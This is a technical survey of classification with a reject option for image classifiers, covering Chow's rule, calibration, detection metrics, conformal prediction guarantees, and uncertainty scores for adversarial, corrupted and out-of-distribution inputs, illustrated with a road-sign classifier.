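# Rejecting adversarial, corrupted and out-of-distribution inputs: uncertainty estimates, prediction sets and their guarantees

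## Why a model should sometimes refuse an input, and what can be guaranteed

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An ordinary classifier labels every input it receives, even when it has no good basis for an answer. Classification with a reject option, also called selective classification, lets the model reject an input, giving no prediction and passing the input to a fallback such as a person or a slower model. C. K. Chow worked out the basic theory in papers of 1957 and 1970, and interest revived when neural networks came into use in hospitals, banks and cars. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the examples of a car that slows down in dense fog because its visual input has degraded, and a diagnostic model that passes an unclear tumour to a radiologist.

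### Three kinds of bad input

A classifier that reads road signs for a car might be trained on photographs of forty kinds of sign. For each new photograph, it outputs an estimated probability for each kind of sign, and the forty probabilities add up to one. Its confidence is the largest of these probabilities.

Suppose someone changes each pixel of a stop-sign photograph by an amount too small to notice, choosing the changes so that the classifier outputs "speed limit 80". A person would still read the sign correctly. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the largest change the attacker may make is its radius. This case differs from others because the attacker can search for the worst change within the radius. An attacker who knows the rule for rejecting inputs can search for a change that both fools the classifier and avoids rejection.

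Fog, sensor noise and heavy compression also damage photographs, but nobody chooses this damage to fool the model. The true label usually stays the same (a stop sign in mist is still a stop sign), though thick enough fog will hide the object completely and leave nothing to label.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the training one. A foreign sign of a type missing from the forty classes is a "near" example because it resembles the training data, while a photograph of lunch is a "far" one. An OOD input may have no correct label, in which case all forty answers are wrong and rejection is the only right response. The classifier has no direct way to indicate this, because its forty probabilities must add up to one even for the lunch photograph.

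*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) draws an older distinction between ambiguity rejection, where an input fits several labels, and novelty rejection, where it lies in a region with little or no training data. Fog tends to produce ambiguity, and the lunch is a novelty. An attacked image need not look like either, since the attacker wants the classifier to be both confident and wrong.

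### Chow's rule

Chow assigned a loss of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to an error and c to a rejection. If the most probable label has probability p, answering with that label has an expected loss of 1 − p, while rejecting has a loss of c. The best policy is therefore to reject when p is below 1 − c. When p equals 1 − c, both choices have the same expected loss.

With c = 0.1, one error is as bad as ten rejections, and the threshold is 0.9. The classifier should answer when a sign's top probability is 0.95, because the expected loss of 0.05 is below c. At 0.6 the expected loss is 0.4, four times c, so it should reject the sign. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also allows c to vary with the input. For example, c could be low for handing over to the driver on an empty road and high in the middle of a junction.

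Often nobody can state c, because errors and rejections are measured in different units, such as injuries and minutes of a radiologist's time. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) therefore compares Chow's model with two others. One fixes a tolerable error rate among the accepted inputs and maximises the acceptance rate, the share of inputs that the classifier answers. The other fixes the acceptance rate and minimises the error. The paper proves that all three have the same kind of solution, which predicts the label with the lowest expected loss, accepts the input if that loss is below a threshold and rejects it if the loss is above. If necessary, inputs exactly at the threshold are accepted at random with a set probability. A classifier combined with such an acceptance rule is called a selective classifier. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware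 Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) gives a simple example. It ranks the test predictions by top class probability, keeps a chosen share from the top and defers the rest.

All of this assumes that the true probabilities are known, but a trained model only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for separate classes. An estimation error changes a decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96 because both are above 0.8.

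### Calibrated confidence

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the predictions are right, so that about 80% of predictions made at 80% confidence are correct. Suppose the sign classifier reports 0.95 confidence on each of a thousand photographs and gets 850 of them right. With c = 0.1, Chow's rule applied to the reported confidence accepts all thousand, for a total loss of 150, whereas rejecting them all would have given a loss of 100.

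Temperature scaling is a common fix. The last layer of a neural network produces a raw score z for each class, and the network turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Temperature scaling first divides every z by the same positive number T, which is fitted on held-out labelled data. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, which lowers the confidence. The order of the classes for each image doesn't change, so the predicted label stays the same.

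Researchers measure the remaining miscalibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of risk-controlled image classification, uses fifteen bins of equal width. It treats calibration separately from how well a score ranks predictions. This distinction matters because a classifier that is right on 90% of images and reports a confidence of 0.9 on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence scores are useless for deciding which images to reject.

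Calibration also depends on the model and the distribution of its inputs. A temperature fitted on clear photographs is not guaranteed to calibrate the model on foggy ones.

### Measuring a detector

Most methods for rejecting inputs compute a strangeness score and reject any input that scores above a threshold. The threshold determines both the false alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs rejected, and the miss rate, which is the share of bad inputs accepted. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate.

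AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a score over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random bad input scores as stranger than a random ordinary one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the score ranks inputs, so any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves it unchanged.

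Running a detector requires choosing one threshold, so papers report the false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate, usually 95%. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the bad inputs, then measure the fraction of ordinary inputs it rejects. This measure is usually abbreviated FPR@95, but some papers swap the roles and report the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, so readers need to check the definition before comparing results. When bad inputs are rare, even a detector with a low false alarm rate can reject mostly ordinary inputs. Among 10,000 photographs of which 100 are bad, a detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms rejects 95 bad photographs and 495 ordinary ones, so about five out of six rejections are needless.

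When the "bad" inputs are simply those the classifier gets wrong, another measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve. This is the average of the error rates among the most confident prediction, the two most confident, and so on up to all of them. ("Coverage" here means the acceptance rate. The word has a different meaning in conformal prediction, discussed below.) For five predictions with one error, the area is 0.04 if the error is the least confident prediction and 0.46 if it is the most confident, although accuracy is 80% in both cases.

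These measures can rank two models in opposite orders. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that a higher AUROC for spotting errors does not always come with higher accuracy on the accepted inputs. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and ranks its errors perfectly has an AUROC of 1, but when it accepts 80% of inputs, it is right on only 75% of them. A model that is right 95% of the time and ranks its errors at random has an AUROC of 0.5, yet it is right on about 95% of the inputs it accepts.

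In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict between two copies of one network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The copy trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, was better at telling those photographs from handwritten digits, but the copy with standard training was better at ranking its own mistakes. They propose testing on a mixture of ordinary and OOD images and counting every accepted OOD image as an error. That seems right for the road-sign classifier, since the car acts on an accepted label whether the image is ordinary or OOD.

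### Split conformal prediction

Unlike the measures so far, conformal prediction provides a guarantee, and it does so for any model, however poor. Instead of one label, it returns a prediction set, a list of labels that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α, where the user picks α. This probability is called the set's coverage. The commonly used version is split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes roughly as follows.

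Train the classifier on one body of data. Then take n labelled images that played no part in the training; these are the calibration set. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when label y looks wrong for image x, for example one minus the probability that the classifier gives to y. Then:

1. Compute the score of each calibration image at its true label, which gives S₁, …, Sₙ.
2. Let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
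3. Let q be the k-th smallest calibration score. If k is greater than n, let q be infinite.
4. For a new image x, return every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

The proof assumes only that the n calibration examples and the test example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The scores are exchangeable too, because the score function was fixed beforehand on other data.

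Let Sₙ₊₁ be the score of the test image at its true label, which is not observed. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. Because q is the k-th smallest calibration score, this happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores are strictly below Sₙ₊₁. Sₙ₊₁ is not strictly below itself, so this is the same as fewer than k of all n + 1 scores being strictly below Sₙ₊₁.

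Call any score Sᵢ "low" if fewer than k of the n + 1 scores lie strictly below it. At least k scores are always low, namely the first k in sorted order, so the expected number of low scores is at least k. This expected number is the sum of each score's probability of being low, and these n + 1 probabilities are equal because the scores are exchangeable. Each probability is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. In particular, Sₙ₊₁ is low with probability at least 1 − α, which proves the coverage.

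If no two scores tie, exactly k of them are low, so the coverage equals k/(n + 1), which exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

For n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Without ties, the coverage is exactly 90%. If the 90th score is 0.85, the set contains every sign the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15. A clear stop sign with 0.97 on "stop" yields that single label. A misty speed limit sign with 0.45 on "50" and 0.38 on "80" yields both labels. An image whose probability is spread over all forty signs, with none reaching 0.15, yields an empty set.

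The "+ 1" in the formula matters when data are scarce. With ten calibration images and a 90% target, the formula gives the 10th smallest score. Without the "+ 1" it would give the 9th, whose coverage is only 9/11, about 82%. With fewer than nine images, k exceeds n, and the method returns all forty labels every time.

The guarantee is marginal, which means that it averages over test inputs and possible calibration sets. Coverage with a particular calibration set may be higher or lower than this average. For independent data without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of coverage across random calibration sets. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, it is a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Coverage can also vary across inputs. If 5% of photographs are foggy and the prediction sets contain the true sign for only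 half of those, 92% coverage on the clear ones still brings the average to about 90%.

An attacked image violates the proof's one assumption. The attacker chose the image for its effect on the classifier, so its score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the hundred. A foggy image also violates the assumption if the calibration photographs were all clear. If they include fog in the proportion that the car will encounter, the guarantee holds, but only on average over clear and foggy images together.

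### Four promises

The claim that a system "knows when it does not know" can mean any of four things, and a system can satisfy one of them without satisfying the others.

| Promise | What stays within a bound | A useless rule that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How often the prediction set lacks the true label | Always return all forty labels |
| False alarms | The share of ordinary inputs rejected | Accept everything |
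| Misses | The share of bad inputs accepted | Reject everything |
| Errors among accepted inputs | The share of accepted answers that are wrong | Reject everything, or nearly everything |

Coverage is the one most often mistaken for accuracy. Suppose there are only two labels and the system acts only on sets with a single label. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work out how often those answers are wrong. A set with both labels always contains the truth and an empty set never does. So if the sets lack the true label with probability exactly α, then α equals the probability of an empty set plus the probability of a single-label set that is wrong. The error rate among single-label sets is therefore (α − P(empty)) / P(single). With α = 0.1, no empty sets, and single-label sets on 40% of inputs, a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong,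 while coverage stands at 90% as promised. (The formula is exact for a randomised version of the method that learns each true label before the next prediction. With one fixed calibration set it needs an allowance for the luck of the draw.)

The error rate among accepted inputs depends on how common bad inputs are, which neither the false alarm rate nor the miss rate reflects. Suppose the car receives 950 ordinary photographs of signs and 50 pictures of other things. The rule rejects 95 of the ordinary photographs (a false alarm rate of 10%) and accepts 20 of the bad pictures (a miss rate of 40%). If the classifier mislabels 17 of the 855 ordinary photographs it accepts, then 37 of its 875 answers are wrong, about 4%. If 500 bad pictures arrive and both rates stay the same, 217 of 1,055 answers are wrong, about 21%. An attacker has some control over the mix of inputs, so it is hard to bound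 this error rate without making assumptions about that mix.

A rule that rejects every input misses no bad input and gives no wrong answer. Its error rate among accepted inputs is zero divided by zero. Franc and colleagues leave this undefined, while Li and colleagues set it to zero, which would make the rule look perfect. If a rejection counts as returning all the labels, coverage is 100%. Only the false alarm rate, which is also 100%, shows the problem. A bound on misses or errors therefore means little without a bound on false alarms or a minimum acceptance rate.

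### Five positions

Researchers disagree about which of these promises to make for bad inputs. One group relies on the model's own uncertainty, expecting a good enough score to separate bad inputs from normal ones, and uses experiments to measure how well it does. A second group bounds only the false alarm rate. It uses conformal p-values, which rank a new input's strangeness among the calibration scores and so require no assumption about what bad inputs look like. A third group assumes that the attacker can change an input only within a fixed radius, and seeks certificates, which are proofs that no change to a given input within that radius can alter the output in a stated way. A fourth group allows any test inputs and uses abstention to limit the errors they cause, accepting that some inputs will be rejected needlessly. Sceptics argue against relying on detection, because recognising an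 attacked image may be as hard as classifying it correctly, and recognising unfamiliar inputs may be impossible without assumptions about what they will be.

Everyone in this dispute accepts the conformal proof. They disagree about what can be assumed about an input when exchangeability no longer holds. Some assume that the input will look unusual to the model, some that it lies within a known distance of an ordinary image, and some assume nothing. The weaker the assumption, the more ordinary inputs a system may have to reject to keep its guarantee. Sceptics doubt that this tradeoff is worthwhile when the same effort could go into a classifier that reads an altered stop sign correctly.

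## First view: a model's own uncertainty can flag bad inputs

The way to flag bad inputs with the least extra computation is to reuse numbers the classifier has already computed, such as its raw scores and probabilities. If these numbers differ between ordinary signs and bad inputs, a threshold on them can serve as a rejection rule. Such a rule adds almost no computation, gives a score for any image, and needs no assumption about who or what altered it.

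More elaborate checks often add little. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested a score that applies six mild changes to each image, such as a small rotation or JPEG compression, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. On clean images, this score was worse than plain softmax confidence at identifying the classifier's mistakes in every model family tested. For frozen convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

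Their explanation starts from the margin, the gap between the two highest raw scores. A change to the image can alter the predicted label only if it moves the vector of raw scores by at least the margin divided by √2. A large margin therefore already suggests that the prediction is stable. Among images with the same margin, the size of the movement predicted mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.515, close to chance.

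### Scores from one network

The raw scores z₁, …, z_K are usually called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Confidence is therefore also called the maximum softmax probability, and one minus this probability serves as a strangeness score.

Temperature scaling can change the ranking of images by confidence when there are three or more classes. Kalita and Singh write that it leaves the ranking unchanged, which is true only with two classes. For example, an image with logits (2, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.79, and one with logits (1, 0, −10) has 0.73. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 reverses the order, lowering the confidences to 0.45 and 0.54. Such reversals can help a detector a little, but Rabanser argues that simple calibration after training cannot repair a poor ranking.

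The energy score, which Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) write in *TrustMix* as E = −log Σ exp(z_k), keeps information that the softmax discards. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities. This matters for the photograph of lunch, which may have few features of any sign. All its logits may then be low, with one slightly higher than the rest. Low logits give a high energy, which marks the input as strange.

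Suppose a classifier with three labels, "50", "80" and "stop", gives an image the logits (4, 1, 0). The exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 58.32. The confidence is 54.60 / 58.32 = 0.936 and the energy is −log 58.32 = −4.07. A second image with logits (2, −1, −2) has the same probabilities, but its energy is −2.07. An energy threshold of −3 would reject the second image and accept the first, while no confidence threshold can separate them.

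Mahalanobis distance uses the layer before the logits, where the network represents each image as a vector of features h. It requires the average feature vector μ_c of each class in the training data and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how features vary around those averages. An image's score is the smallest value of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) over all classes c. The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images hardly vary. If the variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a deviation of 0.5 scores 0.25 in the first and 25 in the second. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses a version with a single average for all the training images, which needs no labels.

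### Disagreement between several networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. The ensemble averages their probabilities. The spread of a probability vector p is its entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is zero when one label has all the probability. If the M networks give p₁, …, p_M with average p̄, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

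H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I

The first part is the average entropy of the individual networks. The second, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network, which measures how much the networks disagree.

Suppose a second network gives the first image above the logits (1, 4, 0). Each network has a confidence of 0.936 and an energy of −4.07, so neither score looks unusual, but one network's label is "50" and the other's is "80". Their average output is (0.491, 0.491, 0.017), which has an entropy of 0.768. The individual entropies average 0.274, and the difference, 0.494, is the mutual information, which measures the networks' disagreement. If both networks instead output (0.491, 0.491, 0.017) for a misty sign, the entropy of the average is again 0.768, but the mutual information is zero. High average entropy is associated with ambiguity and high mutual information with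 novelty, so the split roughly matches the older distinction between the two kinds of rejection.

An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much compute to train and run as one network. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found that five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the standard one on moderately or severely corrupted images, so size alone does not explain the gain. Rabanser's method needs less compute than an ensemble. It compares the predictions of checkpoints saved during a single training run and keeps much of the ensemble's effectiveness.

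### Training for better uncertainty

All of these scores depend on ordinary training, which rewards confidence in the right label and gives the network no examples of inputs it should reject. Outlier exposure adds such examples, using a second collection of images that belong to none of the classes. The loss becomes the usual classification loss on the signs plus λ times a penalty on the outliers. The penalty is smallest when the network gives every label the same probability, which is 1/40 for the sign classifier. However, someone has to choose the outliers, and a network trained with pictures of lunches as outliers may still be confident about foreign signs.

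Distance-aware networks change the architecture. One example, SNGP, limits how much each layer can stretch or squeeze the distances between inputs, so that images that differ in relevant ways do not get the same features. It then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Ziomek and colleagues point out that such methods usually require changing or retraining the model.

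Evidential networks output an amount of evidence for each class instead of a single probability vector. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) describes a version in which the network outputs non-negative evidence e_k for each class k and sets α_k = e_k + 1. The α's define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over probability vectors. Its mean gives class k the probability α_k / S, where S is the sum of the α's. With three classes, α = (1, 1, 1) and α = (20, 20, 20) both give each class a probability of one third. The first has S = 3 and means that the network has no evidence, while the second has S = 60 and means that it has strong evidence that the image is ambiguous.

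Training minimises −log(α_y / S) for the true label y, plus a penalty on evidence for wrong labels. Sournac and colleagues acknowledge theoretical work showing that this kind of training is not guaranteed to produce faithful estimates of S, though the scores often rank inputs well.

An evidential network can also be added to a trained classifier. *Guided Uncertainty Learning Using a Post-Hoc Evidential Meta-Model* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) presents GUIDE, which freezes the original classifier and trains a small network on its internal features. Training adds more and more noise to the images, starting with the pixels that matter most for the classification, and gradually moves the target from the true label towards equal probabilities. GUIDE therefore needs no collection of outliers, and Barker and colleagues report that it detects OOD images and attacks better than earlier add-ons.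 But it assumes that what the small network learns from noise carries over to those inputs.

Attacks are the hardest case for plain confidence. When Kalita and Singh let an attacker change each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range, confidence separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.37. That is worse than chance, because the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones. Their consistency score, which had been no help on clean images, reached 0.83. (An attacker who also aimed for stable predictions could evade it, though far fewer of those attacks changed the label.)

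Adversarial training, the usual defence, searches at each step for a perturbation that makes the network fail and trains the network on the result. Sournac and colleagues found that a network that is harder to fool can have worse uncertainty estimates. They compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a perturbation radius of 8/255 and AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks. They measured ranking with AUGRC, the percentage of inputs that the classifier both accepts and mislabels, averaged over all acceptance rates.

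IKL-AT, a recent method, raised accuracy averaged over clean and attacked images from 68.1% with basic adversarial training to 69.9%. Its AUGRC rose from 7.85 to 8.00, even though higher accuracy alone would have lowered it. In one comparison, three strong methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images while keeping the error rate among the accepted ones at 5%.

Their own method, evidential adversarial training, attacks the evidence by searching for the perturbation of each training image that most changes the logarithms of the α's. It then trains the network to keep that change small while still fitting the clean labels. The logarithm is useful because if every log α changes by at most ρ, no class probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 cannot rise above 0.61. Training reduces ρ for the perturbations the search finds, but there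 is no proven limit on ρ for a new image.

Average accuracy rose from 70.3% for the best earlier method to 71.8%, and AUGRC fell from 7.68 to 6.52. Most of the accuracy gain was on clean images. With basic data augmentation, the new method scored 88.2% on clean images, 79.9% on corrupted ones and 55.4% under AutoAttack, while IKL-AT scored 85.0%, 76.7% and 56.2%. In that comparison, the evidential network was slightly less accurate under AutoAttack but ranked its answers better. AutoAttack is designed to change the predicted label, so these figures do not measure performance when an attacker also targets the uncertainty score.

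### What happens as corruptions get worse

Later work on corruption starts from a comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, who tested classifiers trained on clean photographs on 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as severity increased, for every method. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the median calibration error across the corrupted test sets was 0.102 for a plain network and 0.072 after temperature scaling. It was 0.043 with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages repeated runs, and 0.032 with an ensemble of ten networks.

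On corrupted CIFAR-10 test sets, temperature scaling had a lower calibration error than the ensemble at the lower quartile (0.022 against 0.031) but a higher one at the upper quartile (0.180 against 0.110). Ensembles also had limits. In a test that mixed DNA from ten known kinds of bacteria with DNA from sixty unknown kinds, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right, even for the best method.

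*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on 19 types of corruption and found that the newer ones were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the clean images correctly with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly with a calibration error of 0.038. As the corruptions became more severe, the newer networks became less accurate but better calibrated.

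This improvement occurs because the network's underconfidence on clean images offsets the shift toward overconfidence that corruption causes. Suppose a network is right on 86% of clean images with an average confidence of 77%, and that fog lowers these figures to 70% and 68%. The gap shrinks from nine points to two, though the network makes more than twice as many mistakes. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images removes the initial underconfidence, so it can no longer offset the effect of fog. For EVA, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. The cancellation also depends on the training data. When they retrained such networks to classify skin lesions, calibration error rose with severity for every design, as in the older results.

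Ziomek and colleagues tried to make the correction depend on the input. Their method, TrustMix, mixes the network's prediction with a cautious fallback, giving the fallback more weight as the Mahalanobis distance grows. It learns the weights only from ordinary held-out images. The table gives its calibration errors on clean images and at the highest severity, for a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer on ImageNet.

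| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, severity 5 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.063 | 0.288 | 0.058 | 0.028 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.225 | 0.034 | 0.101 |
| TrustMix | 0.033 | 0.192 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

In the ImageNet columns, as in Hekler and colleagues' results, the original network is better calibrated on badly damaged images than on clean ones, but temperature scaling removes this advantage. On CIFAR-100, even the best method is off by 19 percentage points on average. Distance is also only a rough guide to failure, since its rank correlation with the network's loss on individual images was 0.32 on CIFAR-100 and 0.39 on ImageNet.

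For rejection, the order of the scores matters more than their calibration, but corruption can disrupt the order too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares networks that classify satellite images. On clean images, the more accurate networks also tended to be better at ranking their own errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.73. Under simulated cloud and sensor noise, the relationship reversed, with the correlation reaching −0.53 in the worst case. The most accurate network on clean images could therefore be one of the worst at deciding which cloudy images to reject.

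### Results on unfamiliar images

For OOD images, the results depend heavily on how the network learned its features. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports results for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on ImageNet and tested on three collections of far-OOD images. The average AUROC was 0.852 for maximum softmax probability, 0.876 after temperature scaling and 0.895 for energy. Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average of these, 0.743, with 0.898 on pictures of textures but only 0.637 on nature photographs.

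The same kind of distance score does very well with a better network. Barkley and colleagues applied their label-free version, with no further training, to DINOv3, a large image model trained without labels. With the largest DINOv3 model they tested, AUROC was at least 0.98 on far-OOD pairs, such as CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) against house numbers. It was 0.970 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a near-OOD pair on which several earlier methods had scored below 0.65.

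Detectors make more mistakes on harder near-OOD tests. With 200 ImageNet classes as the ordinary data, the three sizes of DINOv3 scored 0.714, 0.795 and 0.865 on the SSB-hard test set, and 0.700, 0.800 and 0.908 on NINCO. At the largest size, a more complicated detector based on a diffusion model scored almost the same as Mahalanobis distance. This suggests that improving the features helps more than improving the scoring method.

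Models trained on images with captions, of which CLIP is the best known, can also flag unfamiliar images by comparing a photograph with the names of the classes. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), a softmax confidence computed from CLIP's comparisons has an average AUROC of 0.908 with ImageNet as the ordinary data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) also compares the photograph with texts that describe none of the classes, and reports an AUROC of 0.967 on textures but 0.842 on NINCO. On NINCO, if either the share of ordinary images rejected or the share of unfamiliar images accepted is held at 5%, the other is 61%.

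These large models may also succeed partly because their pretraining data included similar objects. An animal missing from the 200 chosen classes can still be common in the web photographs used for pretraining. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tests CLIP-based detectors on industrial sorting images, which few web photographs resemble, and the detectors generally did worse than specialised methods. Images from a road-sign camera are probably closer to web photographs, but those from a hospital scanner may not be.

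### Overconfidence far from the training data

The main theoretical objection is that ReLU networks, the most common kind, almost always become highly confident as an input moves far enough from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

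Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number t. The point tx moves outwards along a straight line, and because there are only finitely many regions, it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on each logit has the form z_k = a_k t + b_k, where a_k and b_k are fixed. If class 1 has the largest a, its probability is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(a₁ − a_k)t − (b₁ − b_k))),

where the sum runs over the other classes. Every term in the sum shrinks to zero as t grows, so p₁ approaches 1. With two classes, a₁ − a₂ = 0.5 and equal constants, the confidence is 0.62 at t = 1 and 0.993 at t = 10. The only exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the largest a. Temperature scaling merely delays the effect, since dividing the logits by T is the same as dividing the a's and b's by T. Energy can fail in the same way: when a₁ is positive, the energy falls without limit and the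 input looks more and more ordinary.

One reply is that images cannot move off to infinity, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence therefore cannot get arbitrarily close to 1 on real images. This limits the theorem's reach, but the network could still give a photograph of lunch a confidence of 0.999, which is far too high. Such a photograph isn't "far" in the theorem's sense anyway, and how well confidence separates it from a stop sign is a question for experiments.

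Hein and colleagues proposed a training method that starts from inputs unlike the training data, such as noise images, searches around each one for the point where the network is most confident, and trains the network to be less confident there. They found that this greatly reduced confidence far from the data with little change in test error. The training is applied to the points that the search finds, whereas some later methods prove an upper bound on confidence throughout a region.

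Averaging the predictions of several networks can lower the limit. Far enough from the training data, each member of an ensemble gives some label a probability near 1, so the average probability of a label approaches the share of members that predict it. The confidence tends to 0.6 if three of five members predict "stop", but still tends to 1 if all five do. Bayesian methods that treat the last layer's weights as uncertain behave similarly. With two classes and normally distributed weights, if the average gap between the logits grows twice as fast as its standard deviation, the confidence levels off at about 0.98, which is too high for most thresholds to reject the input.

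This argument does not apply to distance scores. In the final region the features also have the form "constant times t plus constant", so the squared Mahalanobis distance grows like t² unless the features are constant there. TrustMix uses this growth, and Ziomek and colleagues prove that its weight on the network's own prediction falls to zero as the distance goes to infinity, whatever values training gives the weighting function. But the proof is about distance between features, so if the network gives a strange image the same features as an ordinary sign, the distance is small and TrustMix can keep the network's prediction. Distance-aware training tries to prevent such collisions, but critics doubt that features learned for telling classes apart can be used to tell whether an input is unfamiliar.

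None of these scores comes with a guarantee on its own. An energy of −2.07 is informative only in comparison with the energies of other images, and an AUROC of 0.9 on NINCO does not guarantee similar performance on foreign road signs. A guarantee needs a further step, such as the one Kalita and Singh add to the margin. They apply their six mild changes to a set of unlabelled calibration images, record the largest logit movement for each image, and multiply it by √2. They then choose a threshold q from these numbers using the ranking rule from split conformal prediction, and certify a new image if its margin is above q. The probability that an image is certified and one of the six changes still alters its label is at most β, which is chosen in advance. The bound held in all 84 runs. Like conformal coverage, it depends on exchangeability, so it may fail on foggy or attacked images.

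## Second view: guarantee the rate of false alarms and nothing more

A company that builds the road-sign classifier can photograph thousands of ordinary signs, but it can't collect a fair sample of bad inputs, because those depend on future weather, objects nobody has thought of and what attackers try. The second group therefore guarantees only how often the system will reject ordinary photographs, since that rate can be established from ordinary photographs alone. The guarantee works with any score from the previous section, because the proof concerns only the threshold.

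The guarantee also holds under attack. An attacker who knows the threshold may get altered signs accepted, which raises the miss rate but doesn't change the false alarm rate on ordinary photographs. The weakness is that the guarantee puts no limit on misses, so a rule that accepts everything would satisfy it. Defenders reply that no method can limit misses for every kind of bad input, and that a known false alarm rate is useful by itself because the company then knows how many needless handovers to expect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) describes this as a division of labour in which OOD detection researchers design the scores and conformal prediction is used to interpret them.

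### The conformal p-value

Let s(x) be a strangeness score that needs no label, such as the energy, and compute it for n ordinary calibration photographs that played no part in training. The conformal p-value of a new photograph x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1).

The system rejects x if p(x) ≤ α. If x is ordinary, this happens with probability at most α.

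The proof uses ranks, like the proof for split conformal prediction. Let k be α(n + 1) rounded down. Then p(x) ≤ α exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores are at least as high as s(x). Of the n + 1 scores, including s(x), at most k can have k − 1 or fewer others at least as high. If x is ordinary, exchangeability makes each score equally likely to be one of these, so the probability of rejection is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α. Without ties, the probability is exactly k/(n + 1).

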